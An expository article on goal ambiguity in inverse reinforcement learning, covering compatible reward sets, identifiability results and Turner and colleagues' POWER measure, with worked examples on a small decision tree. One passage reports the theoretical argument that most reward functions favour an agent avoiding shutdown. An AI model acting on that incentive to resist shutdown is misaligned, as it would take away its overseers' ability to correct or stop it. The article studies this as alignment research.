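# Goal ambiguity: when one policy is near-optimal for many different rewards

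## Policies, rewards and two different questions about goals

Goal ambiguity occurs when one pattern of behaviour fits several quite different goals about equally well. It arises wherever people infer goals from actions. Economists face it when they infer preferences from purchases, biologists when they study animals, and computer scientists when they try to identify an artificial agent's goals.

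A human example shows the difficulty. A woman saves a third of her salary, learns Portuguese and Mandarin, and turns down every lease or contract longer than six months. Her friends agree that she has some goal, since hardly anyone lives like this by accident. But she might be planning to emigrate or to open a bakery, and her savings, her lack of long commitments and probably even the languages would help with either. She may not have decided yet. Another year of the same behavior would make her friends more confident that she has a goal, but it wouldn't help them work out which one.

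Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that attributing goals to agents helps to explain and predict what they do, but that there is no established method for doing it reliably. They are concerned with AI systems, where a wrong attribution could be harmful. The saver example shows a difficulty in building such a method, because evidence that she has some goal can accumulate without any evidence for a particular one.

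### States, policies and rewards

Most formal work uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step in surroundings it only partly controls. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as having 8,000 euros in the bank, passable Portuguese and no lease. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as signing a lease or sending a job application. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, an application might succeed one time in four. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as savings. In the grid worlds that Arghal and colleagues use, the state is a cell of the grid, the four actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

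A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each possible action. "Decline anything longer than six months" is part of a policy. A complete policy also covers states the agent never reaches.

A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or transitions and is the usual way to represent a goal formally. For example, one reward function gives 10 for a posting abroad and 0 for everything else, while another gives 10 for a bakery. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, repeat the usual justification from decision theory, that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some reward function. However, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to natural preferences that no reward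 function can express.

The *return* is the total reward along one course of events, with a *discount rate* γ that makes later rewards count for less:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s₀ is the first state, a₀ the first action, and so on. With γ = 0.9 per year, a posting worth 10 three years from now contributes 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return. The *expected return* of a policy is its average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. One application with a one-in-four chance of an immediate posting worth 10 has an expected return of 2.5.

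A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected return. It is *near-optimal* if its expected return is within a stated margin, usually written ε, of the best achievable. If the saver's best plan is worth 7.29, a plan worth 7 is near-optimal for a margin of 0.5 but not for a margin of 0.1. The margin makes the definition more realistic. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a forerunner of Xu and Rivera's paper, notes that real agents are never exactly optimal for anything beyond a trivial reward function.

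Technical definitions are often stricter than this. For example, *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) defines an ε-optimal policy as one that comes within ε of the best value from every state, including states that the agent would never reach. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can earn the highest possible expected return and still fail to be optimal in the strict sense, because it contains a bad choice for a situation that never arises. Suppose the saver would squander a lottery win but never buys a ticket. This doesn't affect her plans, and her friends never see it. The return from the actual starting point is therefore the more natural measure for questions about what an observer can learn from behaviour.

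### Which goal, and to what extent

The friends' first question is *which* goal the saver has. Inverse reinforcement learning is the formal version of that question. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that does well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher starts from a policy, or from recorded demonstrations by an expert, and tries to recover the reward function behind them.

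A roboticist might want to infer a reward from demonstrations because rewards for complicated tasks are hard to write by hand, while a skilled person can show the robot what to do. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem inherently ill-posed, since several reward functions may lead to the same optimal policy. People often have more than one possible reason for doing the same thing, and Skalse and Abate expect this ambiguity to be irreducible in general.

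How much goal ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using it to imitate a demonstrator and using it to find out what an agent actually wants. For imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help reproduce the behavior. A robot can learn to weld like its teacher even if the reward it infers differs from the teacher's. Goal ambiguity is a problem mainly for the second use, which requires the agent's real preferences.

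To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer must also assume something about how rewards produce behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the agent acts optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by assuming that the agent takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often than worse ones. The choice of assumption affects what the observer concludes. For example, a chess player who leaves her queen undefended either wanted to lose it or blundered, and the observer can't tell which from the move alone.

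The second question about the saver is *to what extent* she is pursuing a goal at all. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) leave the question of which goal an agent is pursuing to inverse reinforcement learning and answer the second question with a goal-directedness score. In their running example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. If the mouse always runs to the cheese, the assumption that it wants cheese predicts its movements perfectly. If it goes toward the cheese four times in five, the assumption still helps, but less. If it picks a direction at random, the assumption doesn't help at all. MacDermott and colleagues base their score on how much better than chance such an assumption predicts behavior, whereas Xu and Rivera score a policy by how much more likely it is to be drawn from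 policies that do well on random rewards than from a less demanding source.

The saver's behaviour looks strongly goal-directed, although the goal is unknown. Behaviour can also fit a known goal poorly, as when a smoker tells everyone she is giving up and buys nicotine patches, but still smokes most evenings. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone lacks a goal, since consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability instead, as Arghal and colleagues warn about behavioural tests of AI agents.

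### The intentional stance

Both scores draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. As MacDermott and colleagues read it, an observer is justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what the system does. Someone who has never seen a chess program's code can predict that it will capture an undefended queen by supposing that it wants to win. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't improve predictions, because the law of gravity is already enough to predict its fall.

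In Xu and Rivera's starker summary, no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is goal-directed, and one can only say how well that description fits. The people who build these scores therefore treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A goal also has to be compared with other ways of predicting the same behaviour. The blog post *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* proposes comparing a goal's predictions with those of a simple model of how the system works, which it links to Dennett's "design stance". If the simple model predicts better, the goal is not needed to explain the behaviour.

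The important case for goal ambiguity is a contest between two goals. Suppose that "she wants to emigrate" and "she wants a bakery" predict the saver's next month equally well. By Dennett's test, each ascription is then equally justified, and the test gives no way to choose between them. The same post suggests naming one goal as representative only if the system reaches it far more reliably across environments than any other goal, roughly twice as reliably as the runner-up. Otherwise there is no clear representative goal. The post presents this rule as an intuition and doesn't derive the factor of two. Still, the rule allows that "which goal?" may have no good answer, even for someone who has seen all of the behaviour.

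Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how one would distinguish a tennis player who aims to win a match from one who aims to win it by a certain margin or within a certain time. Similarly, the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Calculating a score requires specifying the goals under consideration, and specifications can always be finer, so they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure. On their view, a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

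A follower of Dennett could readily accept that last sentence, because the intentional stance was always about fit. The objection is stronger against someone who thinks a high score reveals a particular goal inside the system. While the tennis player is winning comfortably, her play fits "wants to win" and "wants to win by a margin" equally well, and a better measurement of her determination won't distinguish the two.

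### A small decision tree

An example small enough to solve by hand can show exactly how one action serves many goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) study power, which they understand as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They use a graph in which an agent goes left or right, and the right-hand side contains a copy of the left-hand side and more. The following tree is simpler.

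From the start, the system goes left or right. Left leads to A, where the system stays. Right leads to a junction, where the system presses one of three buttons to end at B, C or D. A has the same three buttons, but they have no effect. They are included so that both routes involve two moves with the same number of alternatives, and any difference between left and right comes only from the end states. Each move in the tree has one certain result.

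Going right is an *option-keeping move*, an action that leaves more of the possible end states reachable. Three can still be reached after going right, but only one after going left. Going right keeps options open, as the saver's bank balance does.

Only the four end states carry reward, and each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of draw in their illustrations, but give every state a reward. There is no discounting (γ = 1), which is harmless because every run ends after two moves, so the return is just the reward of the end state. Button presses deliberately carry no reward of their own, because a goal defined over actions could explain any behaviour. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* points out that every policy is optimal for some reward function over states *and* actions, since the function can reward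 the system for pressing whatever it presses.

One possible draw looks like this:

| First move | Second move | End state | Sample reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | any button (no effect) | A | 0.6 |
| right | button 1 | B | 0.3 |
| right | button 2 | C | 0.8 |
| right | button 3 | D | 0.5 |

The best policy is to go right and press button 2, which gives a return of 0.8. Going left gives 0.6, which is 0.2 less, so it is near-optimal if the allowed margin is 0.2 or more.

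A complete policy for this tree specifies an action at the start, at A and at the junction, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 deterministic policies. Three of them are optimal for the sample reward, because the action at A can be any of the three idle buttons. One reward function can therefore have several optimal policies. The same first move can also be optimal under different reward functions. For example, the best plan still begins by going right if the rewards of B and C are swapped, so an observer who sees only that move can't tell which of the two reward functions the system was optimizing.

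## The set of rewards that fit one policy

An observer watches the system in the decision tree many times, and every time it goes right, presses button 1 and ends at B. To find out why, she can look for rewards for A, B, C and D that would make ending at B the best plan. The sample reward doesn't fit, because it makes C worth 0.8 and B only 0.3. A reward of 0.9 for B and 0.2 for everything else fits, and so do infinitely many others.

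### The compatible reward set

The observer's list is the *compatible reward set* of the policy. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, call it the feasible set and define it as all reward functions R for which the policy π satisfies

J(π, R) = J*(R)

Here J(π, R) is the expected return of π from the starting point, and J*(R) is the highest expected return that any policy can get. For near-optimal policies, the definition allows a shortfall of up to ε:

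J*(R) − J(π, R) ≤ ε

With ε = 0 this is the first definition again. A larger ε can add rewards to the set but never removes any.

In the tree, "right, then B" is optimal when B is worth at least as much as A, C and D. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such conditions are always linear inequalities, so the set of compatible rewards is a solid with flat faces. They propose measuring its size by the probability that a randomly drawn reward falls inside it. For "right, then B" this is 25%, because each of the four end states is equally likely to get the highest reward.

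Now allow a margin of 0.1. If B is worth x, each of the other three end states may be worth up to x + 0.1. A single end state meets this condition with probability min(1, x + 0.1), and all three meet it with the cube of that probability. Averaging over x gives

∫₀¹ min(1, x + 0.1)³ dx = (1 − 0.1⁴)/4 + 0.1 ≈ 0.35

The policy is within 0.1 of optimal for 35% of rewards, within 0.2 for 45%, and within 1 for all of them.

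Without a margin, the set excludes rewards that narrowly fail to fit the policy along with those that fail badly. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of someone who eats a muffin when she could have had cake or soup. One candidate reward assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another differs only in assigning 0 to the muffin. Neither makes the muffin optimal, but it falls short by 0.01 under the first and by 1 under the second. They propose grading a reward's compatibility by the size of this shortfall, which seems right for people, who often choose the second-best option.

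### Rewards that fit any policy

Some rewards in the set fit the observed policy only because they fit every policy. If all four end states are worth 0.5, for example, every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh note that no number of further experiments can rule out a constant reward, because an indifferent agent may do anything, including act exactly like an agent that wants B. A method guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would therefore misclassify some agents that aren't indifferent. Amin and Singh don't require methods to handle this case, because people usually study agents that they already believe want something.

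A second kind of trivial reward gives the agent reward for whatever it does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) lists it alongside constant rewards. It can't occur in the tree, because button presses carry no reward. Constant rewards have zero probability, because four independent draws would have to be exactly equal. The rest of the analysis can therefore ignore both kinds.

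### Differences of notation

Two reward functions can also differ without changing which policies are optimal, as when one is in dollars and the other in cents. Amin and Singh call two rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. For rewards attached to states, they prove that this happens exactly when one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. To remove the duplicates, they rescale every reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The sample reward for the tree then becomes 0.6 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 0.4 for D.

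The figure of 35% falls to 30% if the observer rescales each draw to run from 0 to 1 before applying the margin. Without rescaling, a draw whose four rewards all lie between 0.45 and 0.5 puts every end state within 0.1 of the best. After rescaling, B is the best end state in 25% of draws and the worst in another 25%. In the remaining half, its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it comes within 0.1 of the best in a tenth of those draws, or 5% of the total. The margin therefore adds 5 percentage points instead of 10, so half of its original effect came from the scale of the rewards.

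*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, points out that these equivalences hold only under certain conditions. For an agent that makes random errors, changing the scale of the reward is harmless only if the scale of the errors changes with it. Adding a constant is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. For example, a maze runner who loses one point per step will hurry to the exit. If she gets two more points per step, she gains a point for every step she stays and has a reason never to leave. This problem doesn't arise in the tree, because every run takes two moves.

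Rewards attached to transitions allow a further change of notation, *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It starts from an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and replaces the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the agent gains a state's potential, Φ, when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. That term is the same whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

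Here is the sample reward with Φ = 0.4 at the junction and 0 everywhere else:

| Route | Original return | Shaped reward, first move | Shaped reward, second move | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left to A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| right to B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| right to C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| right to D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The 0.4 for the first move comes from shaping, which leaves the returns identical. Someone who looked only at the shaped rewards for that move might mistake the 0.4 for a sign that the system likes being at the junction, perhaps because the system values open options for their own sake.

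Shaping also makes a policy's ambiguity harder to measure. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Baheri's proposal to measure it by the distances between compatible rewards. According to the survey, the result changes with shaping unless the representation treats shaped versions of a reward as the same. Otherwise, the two rewards in the table would count as two goals some distance apart.

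### Goals that differ in substance

Amin and Singh group constant rewards and changes of units under *representational unidentifiability*, which they regard as unavoidable but superficial. Their other category, *experimental unidentifiability*, covers rewards that are not behaviourally equivalent but all make the behaviour optimal in the environment where it was observed.

The second category lets us define *goal ambiguity* precisely. A policy's goal is ambiguous when its compatible reward set contains at least two non-trivial rewards under which different behaviour would be best in some other environment. For example, two rewards might both give 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. The first gives 0.8 for A and 0.1 for D, while the second gives 0.1 for A and 0.8 for D. B is best under both, but if button 1 jams, a system with the first reward should go left to A, and one with the second should go right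 to D.

Amin and Singh give the example of a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square marked x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also care a little about another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. If the observed routes are consistent with both possibilities, an observer can't tell which is true until someone moves the walls.

Whether two rewards differ in substance or only in notation depends on which states are considered. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes an agent that moves from one location to another, either because it likes the second or because it dislikes the first. If those are the only two locations, the rewards are 0 and 1 in the first case and −1 and 0 in the second, so they differ only by a constant. If there is also a third location,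 worth 0 in both cases, the rewards no longer differ by a constant. An agent that only dislikes the first location is content to stop at the third, whereas one that likes the second will continue on to it.

By this definition almost every policy has an ambiguous goal, so how ambiguous the goal is matters more than whether it is ambiguous. In the tree, an observer who sees the system end at B learns which end state is best but not how the other three rank, which could be in any of six orders.

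### What random choices add

The observer learns so little because a perfectly optimal agent never takes its second choice. She can learn more from an agent whose choices are partly random, and Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much more. They consider an *entropy-regularised* agent, which maximises its expected return plus a bonus, scaled by a number λ, for spreading its choices over several actions. Like a Boltzmann-rational agent, it sometimes takes worse actions, but as λ approaches zero it approaches an ordinary optimal agent.

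Write V(s) for the value of state s, meaning the most that the agent can expect from s onwards, bonus included. The value of taking action a in that state is

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where f is the reward, T gives the transition probabilities and the sum runs over possible next states. The agent's policy is then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

Assume the observer knows everything here except f and V. She takes logarithms, replaces Q by its definition and rearranges:

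f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

If she knew V, she could work out the reward. But Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour doesn't narrow V down at all. She can replace V with any function v that assigns a number to each state, and the resulting f will produce exactly the policy she observed.

An agent facing the new f might have a value function other than the v that the observer chose, so this needs proof. Let g(s) be the difference between the agent's real value function and v, divided by λ. Substituting f into the equation that determines V shows that exp(g(s)) is an average of terms of the form exp(γ × the expected g in the next state). An average can't exceed its largest term, so the largest g is at most γ times the largest g. Since γ is below 1, the largest g can't be positive. Similarly, an average can't be less than its smallest term, so the smallest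 g can't be negative. So g is zero everywhere, and v is the agent's value function.

Counting the independent numbers gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy has only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains this gap: the agent's choices depend only on differences between the values of actions in the same state. Raising all the values in a state by the same amount therefore doesn't change the choices an observer sees.

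The same result holds for tasks of fixed length, so it applies to the tree. Take λ = 1 and a system that goes right three times in four and presses the three buttons equally often. One compatible reward gives 0 for A and 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) for each of B, C and D. Setting v to zero everywhere gives another, in which all four end states are worth the same and the reward for going left is 1.10 lower than for going right. Under the first reward, the system prefers some end states to others, while under the second it only favours the right-hand move over the left. Cao and colleagues remark that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a constant value function, as in the second case, and so treat the demonstrator as caring only about the next step.

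The two rewards differ by potential shaping, as do all the rewards in this family, so they produce the same policy in the original tree. But if someone rewires the tree so that left leads to the junction and right leads to A, a system with the first reward will mostly go left, while a system with the second will still mostly go right. The shaping term depended on the old wiring, and a reward written as a fixed number for each action keeps that term after the wiring changes. This difference in behaviour is why Cao and colleagues can recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments.

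More rewards fit an ordinary optimal policy than an entropy-regularised one. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that each reward compatible with an ordinary optimal policy consists of a shaping part and a penalty of any size on the actions the agent doesn't take. If the agent is entropy-regularised, the frequency of each action determines the size of the penalty. Under the sample reward and λ = 0.1, the system at the junction presses button 1 on 0.6% of visits, button 2 on 94.7% and button 3 on 4.7%. From these frequencies the observer can work out that D is worth 0.3 less than C and 0.2 more than B.

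In practice, recovering the reward gets harder as the agent gets better, because some actions become rare. With λ = 0.05, the agent presses button 1 about once in 22,000 visits. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies reward learning with several agents, and its error bound for recovering the exact reward also grows as the rarest action becomes rarer. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterisation to infinite state and action spaces, where the reward can also vary freely wherever the agent never goes.

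The observer also has to be right about where the randomness comes from. Economists have studied the same problem for decades, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists usually interpret the entropy term as reflecting reasons that the person knows and the observer doesn't. A commuter who drives on one day in twenty may have a heavy parcel on that day. The same formula describes her choices, but she isn't making mistakes or seeking variety.

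### When ambiguity does no harm

Imitation, as in the welding example, doesn't require the true reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives a general condition for when an ambiguous one is good enough. Let f(R) now stand for the data that an agent with reward R would produce, and g(R) for whatever the observer wants to calculate from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

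f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

All the rewards that fit the data must lead to the same answer to the observer's question. Suppose the observer wants to build a second system that does equally well in the same tree. Apart from ties, every reward that makes "right, then B" optimal leads to the same behavior, so the observer can use any of them.

This no longer holds with a margin. B is within 0.1 of the best for 35% of rewards, but is the best for only 25%. If the observer picks a reward at random from those 35%, the new system will go somewhere other than B about two times in seven. For example, the observer might choose a reward of 0.95 for A and 0.9 for B when the true reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. Both rewards are among the 35%, but the new system will go to A and earn nothing.

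Predicting behaviour under changed circumstances is harder. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and colleagues on Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The tax had varied so little that past data alone couldn't show what a cut would do. The economists therefore estimated what car owners want and calculated how they would behave under other tax rates. A reward that only reproduced behaviour under the existing tax might have led to wrong predictions for those other rates.

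*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* also shows how badly a reward can transfer to a new environment. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. A reward of 0 for one result and 10 for the other has the same average as a reward of 5 for each, so we can't tell the two schemes apart from behaviour. If the result that has reward 0 in the first scheme then becomes 90% likely, the averages become 1 and 5. More generally, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average in the new environment. This particular ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on states and actions, because the proof relies on rewards that vary with an action's result.

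Researchers can also choose from the start a weaker goal than recovering the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* seeks only a reward under which the agents' best responses stay approximately the same. Even this can fail when the data come from a single fixed pair of policies.

### Many rewards for one policy, many policies for one reward

In goal ambiguity, one policy fits several possible rewards. A man on the night train to Lisbon may have a meeting there, or he may just love night trains, and an observer can't tell which from the trip alone. This is easy to confuse with the case where one reward has several optimal policies. If a woman has to be in Lisbon by Friday and doesn't mind whether she takes the train or flies, an observer who knows her goal still can't predict her route from it.

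In the tree, one policy can be optimal for many rewards, as "right, then B" is for a quarter of all rewards. One reward can also have many optimal policies. If A and C are worth 0.7 each, B 0.2 and D 0.1, then 12 of the 18 deterministic policies are optimal: the nine that go left, and the three that go right and press button 2.

A table can show which policies are near-optimal for which rewards, with a row for each policy, a column for each reward, and a tick for each near-optimal pair. The ticks in a policy's row mark its compatible reward set, and the ticks in a reward's column mark its near-optimal policies. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, so that reward has a tick in every row. A wider margin adds ticks, which increases both the number of rewards that fit a policy and the number of policies that fit a reward. With no margin, a random reward has exactly one best end state,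 but with a margin of 0.1 it has 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 acceptable end states on average.

How the agent chooses among optimal policies also affects what an observer can infer. If A and C are tied and the agent always goes to A, the observer can't distinguish the tie from a preference for A. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* considers an agent that takes every optimal action at least some of the time. With such an agent, an action that never occurs must be worse than the ones that do. This assumption removes even the constant reward from the compatible set of "right, then B", because every action is optimal under a constant reward and the agent would therefore sometimes go left.

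## Why gathering resources and keeping options open serve many goals

Just as the saver's money would help with several plans, going right in the decision tree suits a system whether its goal is B, C or D. We can measure this effect by counting the rewards that each move suits.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues measure how useful a state is across different goals with a quantity they call POWER. For a state s and a discount rate γ,

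POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a random reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, V*(s, γ) is the best expected return from s under that reward, and E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total over an endless future into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

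The formula is for agents that never stop, so we assume the system stays at its end state and collects that state's reward at every step. From the junction, its best option is to go to whichever of B, C and D has the highest reward. If that reward is M, the return is γM + γ²M + …, which adds up to γM/(1 − γ), and the factor in front of the formula reduces this to M. The best of three draws between 0 and 1 averages 3/4, so the junction has a POWER of 3/4. At A, the system can only keep collecting the same reward, so POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. Neither value depends on the discount rate, so both also hold as γ approaches 1.

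A junction with k exits has a POWER of k/(k + 1), so each extra exit adds less than the one before. The second exit raises POWER from 0.50 to 0.67, while the tenth raises it from 0.90 to 0.91. Money probably works similarly. The saver's first 5,000 euros make more plans affordable than her twentieth 5,000.

POWER also depends on which rewards go into the average. If B, C and D were always worth the same, the junction would have a POWER of only 1/2, the same as A. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that puts all reward on one state gives that state the highest possible POWER, even if that state is a dead end.

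### How many goals favour going right

Going right is optimal unless A is the best of the four end states, so it is optimal for 3/4 of rewards. With k exits at the junction, it is optimal for k/(k + 1) of rewards. This fraction equals the junction's POWER because A's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so if the best reward among the exits is M, A's reward falls below it with probability M.

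With a margin of 0.1, going right fails to be near-optimal only if A beats the best of B, C and D by more than 0.1. If A is worth a, the chance of this is (a − 0.1)³ for a above 0.1 and zero otherwise. Averaging over a gives 0.9⁴/4, or about 16%, so going right is near-optimal for 84% of rewards. Going left is near-optimal for 35%, the same share as ending at B. The shares for right and left add up to more than 100% because both moves are near-optimal for about 19% of rewards.

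The system doesn't have to value having options for this to hold. A system that wants C would go right even if C were the junction's only exit, and it gains nothing from being able to reach B and D. The number of exits matters only to an observer who doesn't know what the system wants, because each extra exit adds one more possible favourite that lies to the right.

### The symmetry argument

The figure of 75% depends on drawing all four rewards independently from the same range. Turner and colleagues have a more general argument that doesn't need this assumption. If a reward function makes left strictly better, A is worth more than B, C or D. Swapping the rewards of A and B then makes B worth the most, so right is strictly better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so there can't be more that favour left than right. Some reward functions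 that favour right have no partner that favours left, because C or D is best and right is still better after the swap.

The sample reward's values, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways. In six of them A gets 0.8, and the system should go left. Swapping A and B turns these into the six in which B gets 0.8. In the other 12, C or D gets 0.8, so the system should go right in 18 of the 24 cases.

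Their theorems define "most" by considering every way of reassigning a reward function's values to states and counting how many of the resulting versions favour each move. "Most" rewards favour a move if, for every reward function, at least as many versions favour that move as favour the alternative.

Turner and colleagues apply the same count to distributions of rewards. Suppose A's reward is between 0 and 1 as before, but the rewards of B, C and D are only between 0 and 0.5. Right is then optimal for just 37.5% of draws. The theorem still holds, because the count also includes the three versions in which B, C or D has the wide range, and right is optimal for 87.5% of draws in each of those. Right is therefore optimal for most draws in three of the four versions. The theorem doesn't help someone who knows that the first version is the true one. The count also weights all versions equally,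 though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice.

Their result on keeping options open applies to any two moves where the possible futures after one include a copy of the possible futures after the other, with some states swapped. A future here means how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits counting less. The claim that the move with more futures usually leads to more POWER also requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after making the other move. The claim that this move is usually optimal requires that the agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by making one of the two moves there. If A had a door to the junction, for example, the system could go left and still end at C.

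The tree doesn't quite meet the requirement about copies, since the system reaches A after one move and B after two. An extra room on the way to A would fix this, but a second theorem covers the tree as it is. It applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward, so a one-step delay doesn't matter. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of end states, and {B, C, D} is larger than {A}. The theorem also covers endless cycles, which count as end states here.

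Turner and colleagues apply this second theorem to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen forever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other end states. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most rewards, including many that have nothing to do with the game's usual score. They argue in the same way that most rewards favour avoiding shutdown. The theorem is about where an agent stays, so an agent may still pass through a state where it tends not to stay, as a robot might cross the middle of a room every day without stopping there.

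One swap is enough to show that right is optimal for at least as many rewards as left, but not how many more. In the tree, A can also swap with C or D, and the three swaps lead to separate groups of rewards, so the ratio is three to one. Turner and colleagues leave open whether a very large number of swaps always means a stronger tendency. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, later reported a lower bound on the tendency's strength, which rises with the amount of power at stake. Whether such theorems predict how trained systems behave is a separate question.

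### Where the pattern is absent

An impatient system has less reason to go right. If it keeps collecting reward at its end state, going left lets it start one step earlier, so going right is better only when γM is greater than A. This holds for a fraction 0.75γ of rewards. With γ = 0.9, going right is optimal for 67.5% of them, and below γ = 2/3 it is optimal for fewer than half. In the graph that Turner and colleagues use, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward of the next state, so left and right are equally likely to be optimal.

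They also construct a case in which moving to the state with more POWER is usually suboptimal. That state has a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative has 2/3, but moving to the alternative is optimal for two-thirds of rewards.

A small change to the tree produces the same numbers. In the new tree, A is gone and left leads to a second junction, with exits to C and D. Right still leads to the first junction, which now has an exit to B and a corridor to the second junction. The agent can reach all three end states from the first junction but only two from the second, so their POWER approaches 3/4 and 2/3, respectively, as γ approaches 1. But going right is better only if B is the best end state. For the other two-thirds of rewards, it is a detour on the way to C or D.

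Left is better more often, but only by the value lost to one step's delay. When right is better, it is better by 0.25 on average. POWER depends on the size of these differences, while the share of rewards for which a move is optimal depends only on how often it is better. Allowing a margin removes most of the discrepancy. With a margin of 0.1 and γ very close to 1, right is near-optimal for every reward and left for only 76% of them.

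Options are also worth little to an agent that can't find them. Turner and colleagues remark that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, though it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They describe two rooms with an astronomical number of buttons each. In the first room, half of the buttons lead to one end state and half to another. The second room has three end states, but two of them have only one button each. An agent that learns by trial and error will find both end states in the first room and almost certainly only one in the second. The second room has more POWER by the original definition, but the first is more useful to this agent. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant of POWER based on the policies that an agent knows.

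The pattern can remain even when randomness makes the theorem inapplicable. Suppose each button at the junction fails one time in ten, and a failure leaves the system permanently in a worthless state. The futures on the right no longer include an exact copy of going to A, but going right is still optimal for 67.5% of rewards.

### A move and a whole policy

In all of these results, a move counts as optimal for a reward if *some* optimal policy begins with it. The rest of the policy can differ between rewards. For example, a system rewarded for B should go right and press button 1, while one rewarded for C should go right and press button 2. The two rewards share an optimal first move, but no single policy is optimal for both.

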